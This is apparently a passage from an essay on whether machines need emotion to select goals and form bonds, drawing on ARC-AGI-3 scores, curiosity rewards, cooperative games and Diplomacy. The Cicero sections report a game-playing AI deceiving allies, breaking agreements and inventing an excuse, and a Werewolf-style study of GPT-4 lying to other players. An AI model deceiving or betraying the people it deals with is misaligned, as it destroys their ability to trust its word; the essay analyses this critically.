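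Keramati and Gutkin do not claim that all human aims work in this way. If every aim did, a person would be a more complicated version of Liu and colleagues' agent. Their theory covers only rewards that correspond to something the body regulates, and they leave social rewards and the attraction of novelty for future work. They also accept that animals may sacrifice their own stability for their young. Hunger strikers are an even harder case, because they let the deviation from their body's ideal state grow for weeks for a political cause. The theory would fit any behaviour if it counted such a cause as another variable with an ideal value.

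The other candidate for a fixed objective is evolutionary fitness, roughly the number of descendants who carry one's genes. Natural selection shaped human motives according to their effect on fitness, but people do not choose their actions by that measure. They use contraception, adopt children, and spend years on chess. They inherited desires for food, sex, company and status because those desires led to descendants in the past, and they still have the desires when acting on them no longer does so. A final objective is supposed to measure an agent's success and also be what its other aims serve. A biologist may measure success by fitness, but people's other aims do not have to serve it, and a couple who decide to have no children are not mistaken about their own aims.

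This reply is awkward because trained programs need not represent their training objective either. Liu and colleagues compare the training of their outer network to natural selection. After training, the network turns situations into weights and no longer receives a reward for survival. One could say that it, too, inherited its priorities from a process whose objective it does not pursue.

The comparison seems right as far as it goes, so a fixed objective in an agent's past cannot by itself show that the agent never selects goals. We also have to look at what the agent can change now. The weights in Liu and colleagues' agent vary with the situation, but the rule by which they vary stayed fixed after training, so the agent, unlike people, cannot revise its priorities in light of experience. A future program could inherit its first aims from training and later revise them, and the reply about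 fitness doesn't rule this out.

### Deliberating about ends

An agent that can revise its final objectives needs a non-arbitrary way to do so. Much research on software agents assumes that agents cannot revise these objectives. According to *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015), the main principle in that research is that an agent adopts a new goal only if it believes the goal will serve goals it already has. This principle explains how an agent acquires subgoals, but not where its first goals come from, and it gives the agent no reason to change them.

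Philosophers have debated a similar view since Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about what leads to an end and not about the end itself. Aurel Kolnai replied in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that people usually have to weigh ends when they weigh means. Someone deciding whether to borrow money for a course is comparing the qualification with security, freedom from debt and whatever else the loan would put at risk.

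Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, thought that Aristotle's view left more room for this than it seems to. Something can serve an end as an instrument, as a cloak keeps a person warm, or as a constituent, whose existence already counts as achieving part of the end. For a person who wants to be a good parent, reading to the children at night is part of being one, and they may have to work out what else is. Wiggins took Aristotle to regard this "discovery and specification of the end" as partly an intellectual problem.

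An agent can test an instrumental subgoal against an end that is already clear. A chess program, for example, can test an attack against the chance of winning, because checkmate has an exact definition. But when a subgoal is a constituent of the end rather than a means to it, a person cannot test it this way, because they are still working out what would count as success.

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, describes how to make an end more specific without deducing the answer from a rule or looking for a means to some further end. He points out that the ends people start with need not be absolute, so "look after my father" does not have to mean doing so in every possible circumstance. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* proposes choosing the version of an end that best fits all one's other ends. The person with the job offer might decide that looking after their father means arranging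 good care and coming home every month, and that the career they want is one that allows this. The chapter *Ultimate ends* extends this kind of reasoning to ends that serve no further end.

Finding the "best fit" among ends is closer to editing a draft than to choosing the highest-scoring chess move. A sceptic can call fit just another final objective, a coherence score that the person maximizes, but fit does not determine how much one end should count against another, and each end may change as the person tries to make them fit. The method may also not give a single answer, since two people could reach different and equally coherent versions of the same ends.

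A machine might be able to do the kind of reasoning these philosophers describe, so none of this shows that goal selection requires emotion. Emotion could still contribute, because in *Rational Deliberation of Ends* people become aware of the ends at stake through a trained perception of the situation, and guilt about a neglected parent may be part of that perception. Chess provides no evidence on either side, because it gives players no ends to revise.

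### Taking up a goal and putting it down

A human chess player also has the fixed goal of winning, but only for a while. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there, but golfers accept rules that forbid this because the rules make the game possible.

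C. Thi Nguyen builds on this idea in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguishes players who care about winning itself from those who adopt the aim of winning so that they can enjoy the struggle. For the second kind of player, winning is what Nguyen calls a disposable end. Two friends playing chess may both try as hard as they can to win, yet an hour later hardly care who won. If they had wanted only to win, they would have done better to choose weaker opponents.

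A human player has aims both within the game and outside it. During play, they rank subgoals by how much each contributes to winning, much as a program does. Their friendships, job and limited free time determine whether they play at all, how seriously, and when they stop. Deep Blue had aims only within the game, and IBM's staff supplied the rest.

Emotion plausibly serves some of its functions in the outer layer, for instance when a player grows bored with chess or notices that a friend is upset by losing. These reactions, like noticing smoke in the playing hall, do not help anyone win the game.

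## Games whose goal is hidden or left to the player

A chess player knows from the start what counts as winning, but a newcomer to the card game Mao does not, because the other players traditionally refuse to explain the rules and let newcomers learn them from penalties. A child with a box of wooden bricks has no goal until they choose one, such as building a bridge.

Players of the card game Mao have to discover what already counts as success, because nobody tells them. A child playing with bricks is left to make a goal. Language models have recently become very good at games with a hidden goal, but this does not quite show that they can find aims of their own without emotion, which would be a much stronger result than Deep Blue's.

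### Finding the goal in ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games with hidden goals. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games have no instructions, rules or stated goals, so an agent has to "discover what winning looks like". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Each game has several levels, and almost the only sign of success is that the next level begins.

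In one game, small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a certain colour and which must differ from it. Clicking on a tile changes its colour. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* that nobody tells the agent what the objects represent, what its actions do or what completes a level. It has to work out that the patterns are clues.

The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the designers tried to rule out shortcuts. The games use no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random. They wanted such a program to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, but tolerated lucky wins on the easy opening levels.

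The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful human completes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the human. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that completes only the first three can score at most 40 per cent. Only actions in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

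ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of the ten solved all of it. This is what ARC Prize means by saying that humans score 100 per cent. The baseline *h* is roughly the median for the people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

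### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

In March 2026 no leading model scored above 1 per cent. The table shows how quickly scores rose after that. A model plays through a harness, software that passes it the screen contents and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes between moves. The provider's version also keeps the model's reasoning and compresses long histories.

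| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), and the September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize). TecStudio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3*, reported the first perfect score in November, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December results. In a run that scored 98.6 per cent, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

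Constantin (2026) draws attention to the gap between the two September figures, but her title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. GPT-6 Astra did need the better harness to reach 99.9 per cent. However, OpenAI gave the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol much the same help with memory, and it scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra faced.

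Poor memory and vision seem to have held the earlier models back more than any inability to work out goals. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) improved GPT-5.6 Sol's harness step by step on the 25 public games. Showing the model pictures instead of grids of numbers raised its score from 13 to 47 per cent. Higher limits on actions and time, a continuous conversation and two notebooks raised it to 70. Letting the model also look back at any earlier picture and read exact colours raised it to 99. None of these changes included the goal of any game, so the model could apparently find the goals once it could see and remember the evidence.

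People may put their own understanding into such a harness. ARC Prize had found that a harness built around a few of the games took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Lehmann and Vahdati instead had models write their own harnesses without human guidance, and some of these came close to the top score on games that had played no part in their design. The models were less reliable at improving their harnesses. Two rounds of revision added an average of 2.8 points on those games, and the margin of error includes zero.

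### Why this is not goal selection

The technical paper lists "goal-setting" among the abilities the games test, and defines it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". The agent is supposed to choose its targets based on its "own intrinsic drive" and cues in the game. ARC Prize has also praised the games for rewarding the ability "to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear".

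An agent that set its own final goals would do badly, because the designers decided before play what completes each level. If it spent its time arranging the coloured tiles symmetrically because it found them pleasing, it would score zero. The standard instructions printed in the paper include the sentence "Your goal is to win." The model is therefore given its final objective and has to find out what winning consists of.

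An agent in such a game discovers the goal from evidence. Suppose a game contains some yellow squares, a door and a few loose blocks. The agent might think it 50 per cent likely that the goal is to cover the squares, 30 per cent that it is to reach the door and 20 per cent that it is to clear away the blocks. It walks to the door and nothing happens. If that rules out the door, the other two probabilities rise to about 71 and 29 per cent. The agent then covers the squares and the next level begins, which confirms its leading guess. A person choosing between taking a job abroad and staying with an ailing father gets no equivalent signal, and Simon's architect cannot discover what his client wants if the client has not decided.

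The games are also closed in other ways. Nothing changes between the agent's actions, so it never needs an interrupt. It has no needs apart from the game, and many of its mistakes set it back only a few moves. ARC Prize says the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. A model that plays them perfectly does no better than a chess engine on the three tests of goal selection.

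The human testers had other aims. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. A few rushed, dropping hard games to try more of the easy ones. These testers decided for themselves what the session was for, and ARC Prize excluded their results because it thought they had probably misunderstood the payments. Many of the other testers seem to have given up early. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20.

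Under the rules in the technical paper, ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level, so the model does not have to decide whether a game is worth continuing. Boredom and frustration may be part of what makes a person move on to another game, and the test does not exercise that function of emotion.

### What to try before anything has worked

There is a better case that ARC-AGI-3 exercises curiosity. Until an agent completes its first level, it doesn't know what counts as success, and no click has earned it anything. In AlphaZero's formula for choosing which moves to examine, the average value *Q* would be equal for every move, so only the exploration bonus could distinguish between them. The agent cannot yet aim for states it knows are desirable, so it has to choose actions by what seems interesting.

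An agent could instead calculate the value of information, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but only if it already has some guesses about the goal. It has to think of the yellow squares as possible targets before it makes sense to test them. With 4,096 cells to click, an agent that treated every cell as equally likely to matter would run out of actions long before it found a pattern.

The early entries to the competition got round this with rules about what deserves attention. StochasticGoose, by the research group Tufa Labs, won a preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.6 per cent. It trained a network to predict which actions would change the picture, and favoured those. It formed no hypothesis about the goal and relied on coming across a winning combination along the way. Reki took second place in a later round. According to ARC Prize, its designer added a rule to ignore a type of object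 for the rest of the level if clicking on it has never changed anything.

These rules do part of what curiosity and boredom do for a person, but the designers, not the agents, worked out that change is interesting and that objects that do nothing are not. Newer models seem to need less of this help. Tufa Labs won that later round with a language model that wrote its own code as it played, and reported that handmade tools had made the model perform worse.

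Earlier language models had trouble both forming ideas and giving them up. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded games by two models that both scored under half a per cent. Sometimes a model abandoned a correct hypothesis, and sometimes it "locked onto a wrong idea and couldn't let go". A frustrated person might have tried something else by then, and in Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, prompting such a change is roughly the function of sadness. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided the problem, and ARC Prize emphasizes the compact notes in which the model tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans.

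So the games do exercise a function of emotion. An agent with no sense of what is worth trying would do much worse, and the latest models do better than most people. It is less clear what serves as curiosity in these models. They were trained on a great deal of human writing, some of it about games, and may have learned from it what people find interesting, as Heylighen thinks they learn human values. This would still be a substitute for curiosity, though one that came partly from human curiosity.

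ARC-AGI-3 also exercises curiosity in a reduced form. Players know that each game has a goal and can assume that somebody has found it. A scientist with an odd result, or a child looking at a locked shed, does not know whether there is anything to find and has other things to do. In ordinary life, much of curiosity's function is to get people to start investigating, which the test does for players by putting the game in front of them.

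### Curiosity as a reward

Some researchers have built curiosity into programs more directly, by paying the agent for surprises. At each step *t*, the agent predicts the next situation and receives a bonus that grows with its error:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{game}} + \beta\,\lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here *r*<sup>game</sup> is the ordinary reward, *ŝ* is the predicted situation, *s* is the actual one, and β weights the bonus for surprise. The agent goes where its predictions are poor. As it learns to predict what happens there, the bonus shrinks and it moves on.

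A well-known weakness of rewarding an agent for prediction error is that it can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it will never learn to predict the next picture. One remedy is to reward improvement in prediction instead. If the agent's errors over three pulls of a lever are 4, 1 and 0.2, while its errors in front of the television stay at 4, it is rewarded for pulling the lever but not for watching the television.

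| Source of surprise | Bonus for error | Bonus for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | 4, then 1, then 0.2 | 3, then 0.8 |
| Television static | 4 every time | 0 every time |

With the second kind of bonus, the agent ignores the static and plays with the lever until it understands how the lever works. People can have the television problem too, for example when they spend an evening scrolling through short videos.

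In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda, Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments using only a curiosity reward, without letting them learn from the score. The agents still made good progress in many video games, partly because designers reward progress with new scenes, and a player who dies usually has to go back to a beginning they have already seen. An agent that only seeks novelty will therefore try to stay alive and advance. Routine tasks such as filing a tax return don't reward progress with novelty in this way.

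I think a curiosity reward can be both a substitute for an emotion and an objective fixed by the designer. When a designer adds the reward to help a program win, it serves the function of curiosity, and the designer can judge it by whether the program wins more often. When it is the only reward, surprise is the agent's final objective, and the designer has fixed that objective just as the rules of chess were fixed for AlphaZero.

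A curiosity bonus and a calculation of the value of information lead to different behavior once an agent learns that exploring cannot help it win. An agent that valued information only as a means to winning would stop exploring, but one with a curiosity bonus would continue, at least while the bonus outweighed what it was losing in the game. People will also finish a detective story they know is useless to them, so curiosity, like hunger, seems to work partly as a reward.

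Neither people nor the agent choose to be curious, but people can decide that a particular curiosity, such as the wish to read a partner's messages, is bad for them and try to resist it for the sake of something they care about more. An agent that maximizes a fixed sum of rewards can forgo a surprise when the game offers a larger reward for doing something else, but it cannot reconsider β, the weight given to surprise in that sum.

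### Making up a goal

Minecraft is closer to the box of bricks than ARC-AGI-3 is. Players gather materials and build mostly what they like. The game includes a dragon to defeat, but many players ignore it. Han and colleagues mention several agents built to play Minecraft, including Voyager, which combines a language model with a library of skills stored as programs.

Voyager also proposes its own tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe or cooking meat, based on what it is carrying and what is nearby. It does not choose from a preset list, so its choice of tasks is much less restricted than that of EISBot, which has four kinds of goal. But its designers instruct it to pursue one ultimate goal, which is to discover as many diverse things as possible. Making a pickaxe is a subgoal of this, and Voyager could not give up discovery to make a garden instead.

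Researchers call agents autotelic if they generate their own goals and learn to achieve them. Many choose what to practise by how fast they are improving at each task. Suppose that over the past hour an agent's success rate has risen from 95 to 96 per cent at stacking two blocks and from 20 to 40 per cent at stacking three, but has stayed at zero for ten. It will practise stacking three. Comparing success rates has much the same effect as boredom and discouragement, which would lead a person to leave the easy task and the hopeless one. But the designers chose the rule that the agent should practise whatever it learns fastest, and it has no way to prefer a goal for any other reason.

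The goals people invent are more varied, and often pointless in a way that is hard to explain by a wish to learn. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Guy Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make up scorable single-player games using the objects in a simulated room. The researchers wrote each game as a short program that scores a player's actions, and built a model that produces new programs of this kind. When the model's games were similar in type to the human ones, judges could not tell them apart.

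That is good evidence that a machine without emotion can come up with goals that people find natural. Coming up with goals is part of what people do, and patients with ventromedial damage can find it hard to think of good options. But the model does not adopt any of the goals it writes. It will write a game about throwing balls into a bin and then one about stacking blocks, with no tendency to play them. The human participants did not choose their task freely either, since the experimenters asked them for a game with a score.

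Any test of goal-making has a similar problem. If researchers score an agent in Minecraft by how many different items it collects, collecting items becomes the objective and the game is closed again. If they don't score it, they can't say whether it did well. They could let the agent announce a goal, then see whether it sticks to that goal when the work gets tedious, or drops it for a good reason, such as running out of food or discovering that the plan would flood a neighbour's house. This would exercise more of the functions that interest, boredom and regret serve in people than getting a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would, but someone would still have to decide which reasons were good.

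## Social bonding and games with other players

A Minecraft player who drops a plan because it would flood a neighbour's house may expect to need that neighbour's help later. Or they may dislike harming the neighbour, and would drop the plan even if nobody could find out. Yudkowsky and Soares count honour and friendship among the human motives that other mechanisms could replace, but a chess program has nobody to be loyal to. Simon's theory of emotion does not explain lasting loyalty.

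### Promises, threats and guilt

The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions act as commitment devices, as Collins (2012) summarises it in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Guilt stops people from cheating even when they coolly calculate that they would gain from it. Anger makes them punish a cheat even when they calculate that doing so would leave them worse off.

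A trust game shows how guilt can benefit the person who feels it. Ann decides whether to trust Ben with something. If she does, Ben decides whether to honour her trust or betray it.

| What happens | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann does not trust Ben | 10 | 10 |
| Ann trusts Ben and he honours it | 20 | 20 |
| Ann trusts Ben and he betrays her | 0 | 30 |

If Ben cares only about these payoffs, he will take the 30. Ann can see this, so she keeps her 10, and Ben gets 10 as well. A promise would not help him, because he would make the same promise whether or not he meant it. Now suppose betraying Ann would make Ben feel guilt equivalent to losing *g*. Betrayal is then worth 30 − *g* to him, which is less than 20 if *g* is more than 10. If Ann knows this, she can safely trust him, and they get 20 each without Ben ever feeling the guilt.

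This works only if Ann can tell what Ben would feel. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, uses the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but where people need trust, "there can be great advantage in being known to be a blusher".

Suppose that 40 per cent of people would feel enough guilt to honour Ann's trust. If she can't tell who they are, trusting a stranger earns her 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, so she trusts nobody. Now suppose that 80 per cent of the guilt-prone show some visible sign of it, and only 20 per cent of the others do. About 73 per cent of people with the sign are then trustworthy, and trusting them earns Ann 14.5 on average. If everyone in Ann's position trusts only people with the sign, the guilt-prone average 18 and the others 14, even though conscience stops the guilt-prone from ever taking the 30.

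The advantage depends on the sign being hard to fake. If 40 per cent of the others could fake it, they would also average 18, and if more could, they would do better than honest people. Ann also has to read the sign correctly, which EVR may have failed to do when he put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner.

Anger makes threats credible, as guilt makes promises credible. According to Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, Frank's book begins with a massacre in the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. The killers' revenge was unnecessary and brought revenge on them. But a family known to take revenge whatever the consequences may seldom need to, because people leave it alone. Ben's guilt benefits both sides, but this kind of commitment need not. Someone known to refuse any unfair share of a sum of money may get a larger share, which leaves less for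 the other person.

*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) rejects the mathematics of Frank's theory. It argues that emotions can work as commitment devices in assurance games, where cooperating is best for each player as long as the other cooperates too, but not in prisoner's dilemmas, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In the trust game, if guilt lowers the value of betrayal to Ben by 12, to 18, he is no longer tempted. Strictly speaking, his guilt has given him a different game to play rather than made him resist the temptation of the original one. This seems right, but Ann still needs to know which game Ben is playing, and she can still learn this from his emotions.

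### Why chess leaves bonding out

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a definite value. Let *u*(*x*,*y*) be the first player's average payoff when the first player uses strategy *x* and the second uses *y*. (A strategy may include choosing at random.) The minimax theorem says that

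$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v$$

The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee against any opponent. The middle is the lowest average payoff to which the second player can limit the first. Because the two are equal, the first player has a strategy that earns at least *v* on average, whatever the opponent is like. In rock, paper, scissors, *v* is zero, and a player who picks each option with probability one third will break even on average, whether or not the opponent is trustworthy.

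A bond could not improve this guarantee. In the trust game, both players prefer 20 each to 10 each, but a zero-sum game never has two outcomes where both players prefer the same one. Ben would therefore lose by keeping any promise that benefits Ann. He cannot usefully threaten her either, because he cannot push her below *v*. She might earn more than *v* by exploiting his mistakes, but for that she needs to know his weaknesses, and his loyalty would not help her.

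The theorem also helps explain how AlphaZero became so strong by playing only against itself. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) states that sound self-play methods converge in these games on a strategy that carries the minimax guarantee. Real programs only approximate that strategy, as KataGo's defeats show. Because chess tournaments have more than two players, they leave some room for pacts, and two players who agree on a quick draw may both gain on the rest of the field. But chess programs train on one game at a time.

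*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares what happens when a human plays differently than a program expects in a competitive game and in one where the players share a payoff. In the competitive example, the program assumes the human will play the best move against it and expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the program gets 7. In the cooperative example, the program expects the human to help it get 8 points, but the human makes a different choice and both get 1.

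### Playing with unfamiliar partners

Hanabi is a card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Programs that practise only with copies of themselves can develop private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand.

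*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that a leading self-play program averaged 23.99 points in Hanabi when paired with itself, but 20.99 with copies that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The program also did worse with people than one designed to avoid arbitrary codes. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* that self-play agents cooperated poorly even with partners that followed simple rules.

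In the cooking game Overcooked, the two players share a score. Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with a program that imitated human players. The pattern was weaker with real people. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that even in the simplest kitchen, trained agents sometimes stood in a corner, or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again, when a person left plates on several counters.

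More recent programs do much better. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes a program that did about as well with separately trained copies as with itself, although it too learned by self-play. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an Overcooked agent with many partners in many kitchens. When 73 people played with this agent and five others, it earned the highest scores, and the players rated it the most adaptable.

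Language models can now coordinate with unfamiliar partners without special training. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave leading models two hours to write a program that would work well with strangers. The models could test their programs only against copies of themselves. In one Overcooked kitchen, where partners have to agree on a convention as they play, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with themselves and −81 with separately trained copies. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172, respectively. The table shows Hanabi scores for two players. The bot in the last column follows conventions that human players use.

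| Player | With itself | With separately produced copies | With the human-convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with more varied choices in training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| The same model, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| Self-play guided by a GPT-6 Astra program that uses the conventions | 24.3 | 24.1 | 22.0 |

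The agents in the second row cooperate almost perfectly with each other but hardly at all with the bot, which follows a different convention. Fable's program probably did better partly because the model had learned from human writing how people tend to play. But prior knowledge of the particular tasks seems unlikely to explain everything. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens in the new version of Overcooked, yet its programs beat every earlier method that Chirra and colleagues compared them with there.

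Partners in Hanabi and Overcooked always get the same score, so nobody can gain by betraying a partner. Ben would likewise have nothing to gain from betrayal in the trust game if it earned him 0 instead of 30. Hanabi and Overcooked therefore exercise the ability to understand a partner, which bonding also requires, but they don't test loyalty.

### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy does include the temptation to betray an ally. Each of the seven players gains score at the others' expense, but two can gain together at the expense of the other five, largely by supporting each other's attacks. A player who has promised support can attack the ally instead.

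Researchers first built programs for a version of Diplomacy without messages, in which players can communicate only through their moves. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, a program that combined imitation of human games with a short search. It ranked in the top 2 per cent of players on a popular website.

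The next program, DORA, learned without any human games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, first tested the method on a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, where it took 87 per cent of the points in 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, where an equal share would be 14.3 per cent, a single DORA among six copies of SearchBot got only 11 per cent, and a single SearchBot among six DORAs got 1.1 per cent. When two DORAs were trained separately, each also did badly among copies of the other. An order to support an attack works only if it exactly matches the attack, so players who have settled on different habits fail to help each other.

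Diplodocus, the program in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy*, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of it had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. DORA therefore struggled mostly because it hadn't learned human habits of cooperation. A program that learned them could do very well, even though nothing made it keep an agreement when breaking it would be to its advantage.

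### Cicero

Meta's Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, including the messages between players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains that Cicero first predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation. It then chose its own move and the move it wanted its partner to make, and a language model turned this plan into a message. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

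Cicero played 40 games in an online league, against 82 people who did not know one player was a machine. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

Cicero's messages may have contributed little to its success. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, some of which could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that count towards winning, which was too small an effect to distinguish from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero won 20 of another 24 games with human players, but when it suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person made it only 10.9 per cent of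 the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when another person suggested it.

Cicero's rule for choosing its final move contains something a little like guilt:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \big[u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

Here *u*(*a*) is the expected result of a move, and τ(*a*) is the probability that a human would make it after the same conversation. Suppose Cicero has promised to support an ally, and the promise makes τ 50 per cent for supporting the ally and 1 per cent for attacking it. The second term is then higher for support by 0.003 × log 50, or about 0.012. If results run from 0 to 1, Cicero will attack whenever that raises its expected result by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

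These probabilities are invented, but they show how weak the restraint is. The restraint also depends on what people usually do, and the promise matters only as far as it affects that. If most people in Cicero's position would betray the ally, the term would favour betrayal.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta's team wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Cicero based its messages on the move it was planning at the time. An article in The Conversation went further and said that it "always plays straight".

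Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, looked through the transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend it. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After a ten-minute system failure, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

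Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to count broken commitments by comparing messages with the moves that followed. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.8 per cent of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5 per cent of their messages to each other. These rates are rough, because about half of the cases the software flagged were not broken commitments.

The examples and the counts are compatible. Cicero apparently broke its word less often than people did, but at least once it seems to have deceived an ally from the start. Being honest about its current plan also didn't make Cicero reliable, because it recalculated that plan every time it sent or received a message and could drop a sincere promise a minute later. Ann needs to know what Ben will do once she has trusted him, not just what he intends when he makes the promise.

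In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, people knew that a machine was playing. They marked about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies (273 messages), compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to each other (45 messages). The researchers connect this with a belief that Cicero does not hold grudges. If they are right, people lied to Cicero more because it lacked the deterrent that Frank thinks anger provides. However, nobody varied whether Cicero held grudges, and people may also lie more readily to a machine because they don't care about its feelings.

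### Loyalty until the end of the game

Social bonding means forming lasting ties that make agents reliable to each other even when they could gain by betrayal. An alliance in Diplomacy barely fits this definition. It ends with the game at the latest, and while it lasts, its only value under the rules is its effect on the score. If both allies know which turn is the last, neither loses anything later by attacking the other on that turn. If both foresee this, they have less reason to be loyal on the turn before.

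People sometimes stay loyal anyway, because they are friends or expect to play together again. The league that Cicero entered hid usernames during games, so players could not easily recognise someone who had betrayed them in an earlier game. This made the games a fairer test of play but removed much of the reason to be loyal. Cicero's designers say it did not model how its messages might affect its relationships, even within a single game. Cicero still did better than most people, which suggests that these games gave little advantage to players who could form a bond.

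Diplomacy exercises only part of social bonding. A player has to judge who will cooperate for the next few turns and persuade others to cooperate. Cicero's success is good evidence that calculation can substitute for feeling in these tasks, but not that it can keep an agent loyal when loyalty seriously harms the agent's own interests.

Social deduction games such as Werewolf instead exercise lying and the detection of lies. A few players are secretly wolves, who kill the others one by one while everyone debates whom to vote out. Park and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar game in which the language model GPT-4 killed other players and persuaded the survivors that it was innocent. But in Werewolf the cards determine each player's side, and a wolf cannot change sides for a better offer. Because the rules fix players' loyalties, a machine could win every game without being able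 to form a bond of its own.

### Substitutes for a conscience

Outside games, people already rely on other mechanisms besides guilt to make each other trustworthy. One is reputation. Suppose Ann and Ben play the trust game repeatedly, with a probability δ of another round after each one, and Ann never trusts him again if he betrays her. Betrayal gains Ben 10 now and costs him 10 in every later round, so honesty pays if

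$$10\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots) = \frac{10\,\delta}{1-\delta} \geq 10$$

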